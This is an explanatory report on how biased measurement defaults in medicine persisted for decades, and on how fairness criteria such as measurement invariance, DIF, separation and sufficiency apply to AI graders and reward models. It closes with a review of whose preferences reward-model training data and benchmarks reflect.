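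### The record so far

The table leaves out bone density because specialists have deliberately kept the common norm, and it isn't clearly an error. The last column counts the years from the first warning to a rule change, or to 2026 if there has been none.

| Instrument | Introduced | First published warning | Study that changed minds | Change of rule | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingertip oximeter | 1980s | 1990 | 2020 | Draft only (2025) | 36 so far |
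| Race adjustment for lung volume | 1974 | 1897 | 2012 | 2023 | 49 from introduction |
| Race multiplier for kidney function | 1999 | 2019 or earlier | 2021 | 2021 | 2 or more |
| Health care need score | By 2013 | 2019 | 2019 | None | 7 so far |
| Infant growth chart | 1977 | 1984 or earlier | About 1993 | 2006 | 22 or more |
| Bone age atlas | 1950 | 1963 | None | None | 63 so far |

The dates of introduction are uncertain. Somasundaram and colleagues say the atlas first appeared in 1959, but that was the second edition, and Alshamrani and colleagues list a test of the atlas from 1956. The lung adjustment became standard only some time after it was introduced, so the practice lasted 49 years if counted from its introduction in 1974, but 18 if counted from the professional societies' recommendation in 2005. The health care score is a commercial product, and 2013 is only the first year in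 the data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

The date of the first warning depends on what counts as one. HP's figures for its ear oximeter showed larger errors in Black subjects in 1976, while the oximeter reports from the late 1980s were anecdotal. Kelly Miller's 1897 reply to Hoffman was about what smaller lungs mean and came long before the modern adjustment. The 2019 date for the kidney multiplier is when the wider movement against race in clinical equations began, and individual critics may have written earlier. Whitehead and Paul cite the 1984 paper on growth charts as their own. The 1963 study of bone age covered white children, and the earliest comparison with Black children that Alshamrani and colleagues list is from 1993.

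Choosing a study that changed minds requires hindsight. A 2012 study found that a given lung volume carries the same risk of death whatever a person's race, but a new set of race-specific equations appeared the same year, so the finding clearly didn't persuade everyone at once. In the kidney case, the task force began work before the 2021 study, which mainly supplied a replacement equation. Which rule change to count is also debatable. If the FDA's 2013 advice to include a few dark-skinned volunteers counts, the delay for oximeters shrinks to 23 years. A revised US growth chart had already replaced the 1977 one in 2000, but it was still a reference rather than a standard, and only about half of the infants in its data had ever been breastfed.

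Despite these uncertainties, researchers usually noticed a problem long before anyone fixed it. Warnings appeared within about 7 years of the growth chart's introduction, about 13 years of the atlas's, and a decade or so of the oximeter's. The kidney multiplier was an exception, facing little public challenge for some twenty years before changing rapidly.

### Why the defaults stayed hidden

The growth chart's name came to obscure where its data were from. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) converted the percentiles into Z-scores, WHO recommended them to every country, and specialists called the result the NCHS/WHO International Growth Reference. A nurse in Kenya could not tell from that name that the chart used data from Ohio. The source is even harder to see with AI models for bone age, because they return a number of months without showing a picture from the atlas.

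Developers also base new instruments on old ones. The FDA, for example, clears oximeters that resemble earlier models. Bunch and colleagues tested a digital replacement for the bone age atlas. Its makers had edited modern X-rays until the features of each bone matched the old pictures. Two radiologists reread 96 X-rays, half with each atlas. They chose the same picture as in their original readings 81% of the time with the new atlas and 85% with the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. The study was a fair test of workflow, and the new atlas was faster and led to fewer mistakes in reports. But the benchmark for a correct answer always included a reading with the old atlas, so the study couldn't have shown that the new one was more accurate for today's children.

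Replacing the original data is also hard. The Ohio researchers repeatedly exposed healthy children to radiation, which few ethics committees would now permit. Even though WHO wanted a new growth standard, it took 16 years to get from its working group to the new standard.

People had little reason to look for these errors because they barely showed in the averages. In Somasundaram and colleagues' study, the Cincinnati model's estimates were 8.24 months too high for Hispanic children and 3.05 months too high for everyone else. Including the 216 Hispanic children raises the average overestimate by only 0.15 months. Even when trials record participants' ethnicity, researchers rarely report results for each group.

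Once an instrument is in use, other decisions and tools come to depend on it. *Impact of New WHO Growth Standards on the Prevalence of Acute Malnutrition*, from the CDC, deals with feeding programs in Darfur. Such programs had used the old growth reference to decide which children to admit. Replacing that reference changes who gets food and makes this year's malnutrition rate hard to compare with last year's. Similarly, sleep clinics count drops in oximeter readings, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that new algorithms use those readings to predict illness.

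Finally, the people who received the warnings often couldn't act on them. A doctor who reads that an oximeter is inaccurate on dark skin can distrust it but can't recalibrate it. The studies that Alshamrani and colleagues collected have concluded since 1963 that the atlas needs to be modified or used with caution, but no organization is responsible for modifying it. Growth charts, lung norms and kidney equations each had a body that could issue a new rule, which probably helped. However, the FDA has had authority over oximeters throughout and still has only a draft.

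### What brought the errors to light

The oximeter's error became widely known through hospital records, which included blood tests that doctors had ordered for other reasons. The Cincinnati study likewise used existing X-rays of injuries and the children's dates of birth. Such data are cheap, and the patients are more varied than laboratory volunteers. But nobody designed the records to test instruments, so they may omit illnesses or other details that matter.

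The growth chart's error was found because a group known to be healthy scored badly on it. This kind of check requires only confidence that the group as a whole is healthy, not a true measurement for each child, so it can be used for norms, for which paired measurements are unavailable.

Later outcomes exposed the faults in both lung norms and the health care score, but this took much longer for the lung norms. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the score with patients' health over the following year. The survey that later linked lung volume to deaths examined people between 1988 and 1994, so researchers could not use it to study ten-year survival until the early 2000s.

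Outsiders asked questions that specialists had stopped asking. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, medical students first led the movement to reconsider race in clinical equations, and it gained momentum after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. The students could ask why a formula contained a term for race without taking new measurements. Students learning an equation have to look at each part of it, whereas experienced doctors see only the result. An anthropologist drew attention to the bias in oximeters, and the team that exposed the bias in the health care score worked independently of its developer.

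COVID-19 then raised the number of people whose treatment depended on an oximeter, which made a finding from before the pandemic urgent. In Britain, the NHS Race and Health Observatory warned in 2021, at the height of the pandemic, that readings could be seriously misleading for Black and minority ethnic people, according to its *Statement in response to publication of the Equity in Medical Devices* review.

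Paired measurements could have revealed errors earliest. Jubran and Tobin used them for oximeters in 1990, and any large hospital could have compared bone age with birth dates soon after the atlas appeared. Students might also have questioned the kidney multiplier in 1999, since the equation was public, but they would have been less likely to get it replaced without a better equation. Checks against deaths were possible only after people had died, and nobody would choose to wait for a pandemic to reveal an error. Finding the oximeter error earlier would not have been enough, because researchers had found it by 1990 and nobody was obliged to respond.

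### The British review

In April 2021 the observatory called for a review of oximeters. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *UK government backs all recommendations made following review of bias* reports that the government commissioned a wider review that November. A panel led by Margaret Whitehead, a professor of public health, spent 15 months on the review. Its report, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Equity in Medical Devices* (2023), did not come out until March 11, 2024, nearly three years after the observatory's call.

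The panel confirmed the oximeter's error on darker skin and found American studies linking it to worse care, but no such studies from the NHS. This is more likely due to a lack of research than a lack of harm. EXAKT has since measured the errors of oximeters that the NHS supplied to patients at home, but not whether those errors delayed treatment.

Other devices that shine light through the skin had similar problems. Some tissue oxygen monitors read too low on darker skin, which could lead to unnecessary treatment. Jaundice meters read too high in darker-skinned babies, who may then have needless blood tests. The panel called the evidence on these devices mixed and wrote that an "unknown number" of optical devices make no adjustment for skin tone. It also criticized the fact that devices are monitored less closely after approval than new drugs.

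To show how errors add up, the panel included the invented case of Yvonne, a 60-year-old Black cleaner with COVID-19. Her oximeter reading is just inside the normal range, and her risk score is too low for intensive care. When she finally gets there, the ventilator's default settings are for men, and an outdated race correction hides her kidney damage for several days. A hospital that checked only one of these instruments would underestimate the harm to her.

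The UK government (2024) accepted all 18 recommendations, including one that approval of new oximeters should require enough clinical data to demonstrate accuracy on darker skin. In reply to that one, it pointed to a new process in which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) asks applicants for clinical investigations how they will address bias. The MHRA itself acknowledged that more needed to be done. Asking for a plan is weaker than requiring results, and it does nothing about oximeters that people already own.

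### The errors nobody has found

The delays in the table, typically a few decades, may understate how long errors of this kind last, because the table can include only errors that somebody has found. Suppose that one faulty instrument came into use each year from 1977 to 2026, and that half of the faults take 10 years to discover and half take 60. By the end of 2026, researchers have found many of the first half and none of the second. The average delay in their records is 10 years, while the true average is 35. Statisticians call this problem right truncation.

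There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Hardly anyone writes about an error that a manufacturer notices in testing and corrects within months. Cases become famous partly because the delay was scandalous, so a collection of famous cases contains too many long delays. Nobody knows which bias is larger. The six cases show that an error can survive for decades after a published warning, but we cannot estimate from them how often this happens or what share of instruments have such errors.

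The British panel looked beyond oximeters and soon found other devices with possible faults, which suggests that the known list is incomplete. But it chose optical devices, AI and genetic risk scores because they seemed especially prone to bias, so its findings do not give a rate for medical devices in general. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to pick instruments at random, including ones nobody has complained about, and test each on all the groups it is used on.

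## What it means for a score to be equally valid for every group

Anyone who tests an instrument on all its user groups has to decide what counts as passing. If a grader gives answers in Swahili lower scores than answers in English, the grader may be biased, or the Swahili answers may be worse. Researchers who design educational and hiring tests have worked on this distinction since the 1960s, when the US Civil Rights Act prompted them to ask whether their tests discriminated (Hutchinson and Mitchell, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, 2018).

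### An equation for bias

A simple model of a score is:

score = offset + slope × true quality + noise

The offset is what the instrument adds or subtracts whatever the quality, and the slope is how far the score rises when quality rises by one unit. An instrument has measurement invariance if the offset and slope are the same for every group. The formal definition, from 1993, is slightly stricter. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

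F(score | true quality, group) = F(score | true quality)

F stands for the whole distribution of scores, so the noise has to match across groups too. Once you know how good a response is, knowing its group should not help you predict its score. Metric invariance, one of the weaker versions, requires equal slopes but allows different offsets.

Nobody can observe true quality directly or infer it from scores alone. A low average score for one group could equally come from a negative offset or from worse responses. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, without further assumptions, the votes used to train reward models are not enough to separate what labelers value on reflection from their habits and lapses of attention.

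### Three ways a reward model can fail

Suppose that a reward model subtracts half a standard deviation from the score of every response when the user writes the question in dialect. Two answers that deserve scores of 1.0 and 0.2 then get 0.5 and −0.3. The difference is still 0.8, so best-of-N sampling still returns the better answer. The usual accuracy tests can't detect the offset because they compare responses to the same prompt.

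If a reward model gives lower scores to equally good responses when the question is in dialect, applying a fixed cut-off across prompts causes problems. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a developer keeps everything above the standard-language average. Then 50% of the responses to standard-language questions pass, but only 31% of equally good responses to dialect questions do. Filtering training data this way would discard many good dialect conversations, even if the model ranked the responses to each question correctly.

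*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the effect of such offsets, although they varied by prompt rather than by user group. Six reward models each picked the best 30% of 1,512 rated responses. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for a separate set of responses to the same prompt, which doesn't change the rankings within a prompt. This replaced between 23% and 50% of the picks and lowered their average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The offsets had contained useful information, because some prompts really had better responses than others. Likewise, a developer can't safely repair a bias against dialect by subtracting each group's average score, because this would also erase any real difference in quality between the groups.

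AI judges can have much larger offsets. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a paralegal who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more means acceptable. A judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 puts them in the same order but accepts none, while the paralegal accepts three. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge setups with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the judges accepted from 3.0% to 97.9%. Two setups differed by 4.4 points in average score on the nine-point scale, yet ordered pairs of responses almost equally well (59.5% and 59.6% correct).

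A flatter slope makes rankings less accurate. Suppose one answer is better than another by one unit, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1. The better answer gets the higher score 76% of the time with a slope of 1, but only 64% of the time with a slope of 0.5. Extra noise has the same effect, because accuracy depends on the slope relative to the noise.

A reward model can have a flat slope for a dialect if its labelers don't know the dialect well. If they split 55 to 45 on a pair of responses that fluent speakers would split 70 to 30, the best-fit difference between the two scores drops from 0.85 to 0.20. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate slope for each of several near-identical wordings of a judge's prompt, for example with typos or extra line breaks. Developers could estimate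 a slope for each user group in much the same way.

A flat slope also squeezes scores together, which can distort decisions made at a cut-off even when the average score is about right. One judge that Lyu and Thompson tested, based on GPT-OSS-120B, gave scores that averaged only 0.12 points above the workers' scores. But its scores clustered near the threshold, and it accepted 78.4% of the responses.

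An offset that depends on a response's style can reverse a ranking. Suppose the reward model subtracts 0.5 from any answer in dialect, whatever the language of the question. A dialect answer that deserves 1.2 then scores 0.7 and ranks below a standard-language answer that deserves 1.0. If quality has the same distribution in both styles, with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores have no noise, the penalty reverses 28% of the pairs in which the dialect answer is better. A language model trained on these scores would learn to avoid dialect.

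*Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that a consistent bias of this kind, such as a preference for familiar formats, fits the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. So a reward model can predict labelers' votes very well and still have this fault.

### Test questions that favor a group

A test can be fair overall and still contain questions that favor one group. Test designers look for them with a method called differential item functioning (DIF), where an item is a single question. Janice Scheuneman's definition of 1979 calls an item unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever group they belong to. In symbols:

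correct answer ⊥ group | ability

*Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) examines a 30-question physics test and cites a study of 520 students that found two questions biased against men and one biased against women. Biases in opposite directions can partly cancel in the total score, so comparing totals may not reveal them.

Test designers rarely have an outside measure of ability, so they usually use the total score on the same test instead. This lets them find questions that are out of line with the rest, but not a bias that all the questions share.

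Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the method to multilingual AI benchmarks. They gave about 100 language models the same questions in each language. Some languages are harder for the models overall, so the researchers aligned the scales using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages. They then checked whether each remaining question was still harder or easier than in English.

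On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, 48.3% of the tested questions behaved differently than in English, averaged over ten languages. The share ranged from 34% to 63% and was highest in Swahili and Telugu. On a multiple-choice general-knowledge benchmark, the average was 31.8%. For the questions that behaved differently, the chance of a correct answer typically shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. The shares above exclude the stable quarter of questions, so the share of all MGSM questions is nearer 36%.

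The study tested models on questions with fixed answers that take little judgment to mark, so its results don't show whether an AI judge treats Swahili fairly. The models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave more consistently across languages. But a similar problem could arise when people test judges. If a developer translates a set of graded English answers and the judge does worse on the translation, the judge may be at fault, or the translation may have made some items harder to grade. Developers can also apply DIF analysis to rubrics by treating each criterion as an item. For instance, they could check whether "uses plain wording" is harder to satisfy in one dialect than in another among answers of equal overall quality.

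### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Fairness researchers in computing use three main criteria to compare groups. In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's notation, S is the score, Y is the true outcome (here, whether a response is correct) and A is the group.

- Independence, S ⊥ A: every group gets the same distribution of scores.
- Separation, S ⊥ A | Y: responses of the same true quality get the same distribution of scores in every group.
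- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | S: responses with the same score are equally likely to be correct in every group.

Measurement invariance is separation under another name, and DIF applies it to one question at a time.

A grader usually can't satisfy all three criteria at once. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 80 of 100 questions in English and 50 of 100 in Swahili. If the grader has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both languages, separation holds.

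| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 50 |
| Correct answers that the judge passes | 72 | 45 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 4 | 10 |
| Share of all answers passed | 76% | 55% |
| Share of passed answers that are correct | 95% | 82% |

Independence fails because the judge passes 76% of the English answers and 55% of the Swahili ones. To pass 76 of 100 Swahili answers, it would have to accept at least 26 wrong ones. Sufficiency also fails, because an answer that passes has a 95% chance of being correct in English and an 82% chance in Swahili. To raise the Swahili figure to 95% while still passing 45 correct answers, the judge could pass only two or three wrong ones. Its specificity would then be about 95% in Swahili and 80% in English, so separation would fail.

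Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is general. The core of the argument is short. Let the score be a probability, and require that, in each group, 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct, and so on for every score. This is a strict form of sufficiency. It follows that a group's average score equals p, the share of its answers that are correct. Now also require that correct answers have the same average score, y, in both groups, and that wrong answers have the same average score, x. Each group's average is then made up as follows:

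p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

This rearranges to p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x. If p is 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in the other, the same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x is 0 and y is 1, meaning the grader never makes a mistake. Otherwise the groups must have the same p. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a grader can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly the same p.

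The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) found that a high-risk label from COMPAS meant about the same chance of reoffending in each racial group, but that the program's error rates differed by group. Test researchers had already found the problem. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Darlington proved in 1971 that two rival definitions of a fair test were incompatible unless the test was perfect or the groups did not differ on what it predicted. Work on such definitions largely stopped after 1976, partly because nobody could say when to prefer one over another.

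The more accurate a grader is, the less separation and sufficiency conflict. If the judge in the example had a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, an answer it passed would have a 99.7% chance of being correct in English and a 99.0% chance in Swahili. The conflict therefore hardly matters for sums that a program can check, but it matters a good deal for open-ended answers that judges often misgrade.

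### Matching the criterion to the use

The psychologist Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how people use a test as well as on the test itself. This also applies to graders, because developers use a single grader for several purposes.

Separation is the right criterion for training a chatbot or comparing how well it serves different groups. If a good Swahili answer scores lower than an equally good English one, a benchmark will exaggerate the gap between the languages. If the penalty depends on the language of the answer, training may also teach the chatbot to switch to English.

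Sufficiency matters more to people who act on the verdict. If a clinic showed patients only the answers passed by the judge in the table, 5% of the answers shown to English speakers would be wrong, compared with 18% for Swahili speakers. The clinic could set a stricter threshold for Swahili, but it would then reject more correct Swahili answers. Lung function norms involved a similar choice between race-averaged scores, which were closer to sufficiency, and race-specific scores, which met independence.

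Independence is a poor general target for a grader, because equal scores would hide that the chatbot serves Swahili speakers worse. The US Employment Service applied it from 1981 by ranking job applicants within their own ethnic group, which gave every group the same spread of ranks. Congress banned the practice in 1991 after it became highly controversial. Independence is useful in the narrower case where the true quality is known to be equal. If a fluent speaker rewrites 100 English answers in dialect without changing their content, and a judge of factual accuracy gives the two sets different scores, the judge is wrong.

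### Errors and differences of taste

Separation and sufficiency both refer to a true outcome, Y, but many of the qualities that graders score have no true outcome. Arithmetic does have one, so if a pupil explains in dialect that 17 plus 25 is 42, a grader that marks the sum wrong has made an error, whatever anyone thinks of the wording. But if one group of readers likes a brisk answer and another likes a warm one, neither group is mistaken, and the only criterion for how well the tone suits a group is that group's own judgment.

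Lyu and Thompson take this approach to workplace tasks. They treat the workers as the people whose standards the judge should match, without assuming that the workers are objectively right.

When two groups rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders, a single score can't be valid for both. An oximeter has the same problem when it has no information about skin tone. A developer can tell the grader who the reader is, let readers state what they want, or choose one group's taste and say so. Pooling both groups' votes also favors one of them, usually the larger.

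A grader can do harm by mistaking a difference in taste for an error. If it treats dialect as bad writing, for example, it holds everyone to the labelers' taste. It can also do harm by treating a factual error as a matter of taste. Even if most people in some group believe that antibiotics cure colds, their approval doesn't make an answer that recommends antibiotics for a cold a good one.

### Politeness, offensiveness and medical advice

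Politeness is partly a matter of convention and partly a matter of taste. A German business letter that addresses a stranger with the informal "du" usually breaks a rule that most German speakers could confirm. The rule exists only because German speakers share it, but among them it can be treated as a fact, and a few competent speakers are enough to check it. Readers disagree much more about how warm the letter should be, so answering that question takes a larger sample of them.

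Offensiveness is harder, because people disagree about whose judgment counts. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments on a scale of ten questions, ranging from general sentiment to calls for genocide. More than 11,000 people had already rated comments on the same scale. Whether a comment is humiliating depends more on the reader than whether it calls for violence, which is close to a matter of fact.

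Sachdeva and Boudol then looked for a version of DIF by testing whether each model was stricter or more lenient than usual when a comment was about a particular group. They found this in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale would predict, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than it would predict. The groups are the people targeted by the comments, not the users of a grader.

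These departures are not necessarily errors, because they are measured against a scale based on all the human raters together. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier work in which people rated comments differently when the comments targeted a group they identified with. A scale based only on Muslim raters might therefore agree better with the models on comments about Muslims, though it might not. The judgment of the people a comment targets seems the best criterion for deciding whether it hurts them, but a platform deciding whether to remove the comment may reasonably consider other readers too.

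Medical advice combines several kinds of quality. The right dose of a drug is a fact that doesn't depend on patients' opinions. Whether a reader understands the advice is also a fact, but it varies by reader, and a researcher can test it by asking what the reader would do next. Tone is mostly a matter of taste. How to weigh a longer life against unpleasant side effects is a question of values, and the patient's own values should usually decide it. A single score for "a good answer" lets a pleasant tone make up for a wrong dose, so graders should score these parts separately and check each against its own criterion.

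The right advice can also depend on the reader's circumstances. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for most adults with a headache but a bad one for a woman eight months pregnant, since it can harm the baby. A grader that scores the suggestion lower for her does not violate invariance, because the suggestion's true quality is lower in her case.

### Groups that disagree among themselves

Members of a group usually don't agree in their judgments. Lyu and Thompson found that, even after they recalibrated the judges' scores to the workers' scale, the scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. When they split each occupation's ratings in half, the averages of the two halves were barely related, with an estimated reliability of 0.09. Some of this is noise rather than disagreement, because there were only about 15 ratings per occupation, each response had a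 single rating, and the responses differed in quality, but nobody could infer a typical paralegal's standards from such data.

People can also disagree about which groups to use. The textbook chapter *Classification* warns that categories can do harm if they are too coarse, too fine or misleading. For example, "Swahili speakers" includes Kenyan doctors and Tanzanian farmers, who may want very different answers to a medical question.

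Disagreement within a group is a good reason not to treat the group's average as every member's opinion, but it is not a reason to avoid measuring groups. The criterion can include the disagreement, so if 70% of a group prefers one answer, a reward model should predict 70%. Disagreement also limits how often a judge can agree with individual members. A judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen member 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen members agree with each other only 58% of the time.

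An evaluator can use these limits to distinguish disagreement within a group from poor performance by the judge. Suppose one group splits 90 to 10 on every pair and a judge agrees with its members 88% of the time, while another group splits 70 to 30 and the judge agrees with its members 55% of the time. The judge is 2 points below the limit of 90% in the first group and 15 points below the limit of 70% in the second, so division within the second group can't explain all of the difference in agreement between the groups.

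The differences between some groups will turn out to be much smaller than the differences within them. One score may then work about equally well for all of those groups, but someone has to measure them to know. Where groups differ, a developer can use their averages to check a grader without applying those averages to individuals. If a user asks for a blunt answer, the grader should reward bluntness, regardless of what most people in that user's group prefer.

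## Whose preferences reward models encode, and how they perform across groups

A developer who wants to check a reward model against a group's judgments should first find out whose judgments the model learned, which is often hard. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders know little about who labels most preference data, apart from what some open datasets and technical reports disclose. The available descriptions show a shift from a few dozen contractors to thousands of people in many countries, and also to machine-generated labels.

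### The people who voted

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label responses for InstructGPT, and 19 of them answered a survey for the 2022 paper. Of those 19, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and about three quarters were under 35. OpenAI had chosen the contractors partly by how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers, so the researchers' preferences also shaped the data. Anthropic recruited US crowd workers for its first preference dataset, released the same year, and about 20 of them produced most of the early data.

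*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger effort by NVIDIA, in which more than 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions labeled 40,476 comparisons. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. These requirements probably made the labels more accurate, but they also made the labelers less like the general public. All the labelers had to justify their choices in English.

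A fifth of the comparisons are in 13 languages other than English. Chinese accounts for 30% of these non-English comparisons and Indonesian for 2%, or about 170. Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Swahili are missing. The language mix follows the prompts that ChatGPT users volunteered before April 2023, so people who were not yet using chatbots then had no influence on it.

Cleaning the data also removes disagreement. Three to five people judged each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed most, and discarded the comparison if even those were more than 2 points apart. Suppose five people give −2, −2, −2, 2 and 2. The final label is −2, which leaves out the two people who clearly preferred the other response. If the task was a question about code, those two may well have missed a bug,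 but if it was a condolence letter, they may come from a place where people write such letters differently. The filter accounts for part of the very high agreement in the final data, which is 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The companies that recruit labelers may also influence the ratings. Scale AI's labelers, who handled the English and code comparisons, mostly gave firm verdicts. Translated's labelers, who handled the other languages, more often rated the two responses as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its labelers to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

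Other developers use votes from the public. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt and vote for the better of two replies from unnamed models. Its makers reported in 2024 that 77% of conversations were in English and that they expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. The voters are anonymous, so nobody can sort the published votes by age or education.

Some researchers have tried to recruit a more varied group. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) gives a full demographic breakdown of its participants, who are more diverse than those behind several earlier datasets. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a rival dataset, objects that PRISM leans heavily toward Western countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from labelers in the United States,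 France, Italy, Brazil and India. The labelers are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can measure disagreement that other datasets filter out. The dataset still covers only five countries, and its labelers could choose only among the responses they were shown.

### Preferences that labelers could not express

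When a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, religious labelers will choose between them on length or warmth, and the reward model will learn nothing about their preference for religious ones. Similarly, a laboratory that tested an oximeter only on people with normal oxygen levels could not calibrate it for low ones, however varied the volunteers were in other ways.

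Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each participant picked the best of four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips. The researchers had written or selected three of the four responses to express different values, such as traditional versus secular values, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts freely.

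People's choices varied widely within every country, whereas the models' English answers almost all leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people leaned at least as far in both directions as the least extreme models did. When a model wrote four candidate responses in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a single model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, which shows that the models could write such answers but rarely did by default.

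The survey may exaggerate how much these differences matter in everyday use. The researchers built the responses to differ in values, and their main analysis leaves out cases where a participant chose the fourth response, an ordinary one from Meta's Llama. They also used an AI judge to classify the models' answers, and it was right 80–91% of the time on responses whose values were known. But that error rate can't explain why nearly all the models expressed similar values. This similarity is also a serious problem for PRISM, because its varied participants chose among responses that were too alike. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods could not learn traditional values or a preference for security from PRISM's original responses, but did much better with more varied responses in their place.

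### Labels and values from other models

For many datasets, the labeler is a language model. UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from 2023, used GPT-4 instead of human labelers, so a reward model trained on their labels has GPT-4 as its reference population. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's labels were better than careless human ones, but note that GPT-4 is known to favor its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. GPT-4 also agreed with the answer key of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, only 86% of the time.

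Later datasets mix human and model labels. The Chinese company Skywork built its 2024 preference data by combining existing datasets, some labeled by people and some by models. For Skywork-Reward-V2, released in 2025, it used 26 million pairs. People checked a much smaller set, and language models extended those judgments to more pairs. Even complete information about those people would describe only part of the reference population.

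A reward model can also inherit values from the language model it is built on, before it sees any labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, and the Gemma-based one ranked versions of "love" first, while the Llama-based one ranked versions of "freedom"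 first.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. The Llama and Gemma versions became similar only with roughly 100,000 pairs, and a version built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed. NVIDIA used less than half as many comparisons (40,476), but its models were much larger than the ones in these experiments, which had 2 to 3 billion parameters.

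One-word answers are an artificial test. A reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" may still rank two paragraphs of tax advice well, and the Llama and Gemma versions in the study are now old. But the result means that recruiting better labelers may not be enough, because the scores were also shaped by the unknown people who wrote the base model's training text, and nobody selected them to represent any population.

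### Benchmarks with the same reference population

The RewardBench benchmark may miss such problems because its answer key comes from similar sources. A reward model passes an item if it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. According to Mire and colleagues, people decided some of these labels, while others are based on the assumption that a strong model's response is better than a weak one's. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 decided the correct answer for some of the harder chat items, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. For those items, the benchmark is not an independent check on such models, just as a second growth chart drawn from the same children would not be an independent check on the first.

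Top reward models already exceed 95% on RewardBench, so Wang and colleagues consider it obsolete for comparing recent ones. Its successors are harder, but that doesn't make them more representative. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for assuming that everyone shares one preference. A reward model could match that preference every time and still suit some users badly.

### Which Americans' opinions score highest

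Studies of how reward models treat different groups have mostly tested open models from 2023 and 2024, some of which are still popular. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models, and the two that were downloaded most in the month to late July 2026 both date from 2024. Outsiders can't run the same tests on the private reward models behind the leading chatbots.

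Yang compared seven older reward models with American public opinion, using 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and the answers of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income and region. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Yang used a formula to convert the scores into percentages, then measured how closely they matched the share of each group that chose each answer.

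The seven models differed widely in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups better or worse than others. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On average, the models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

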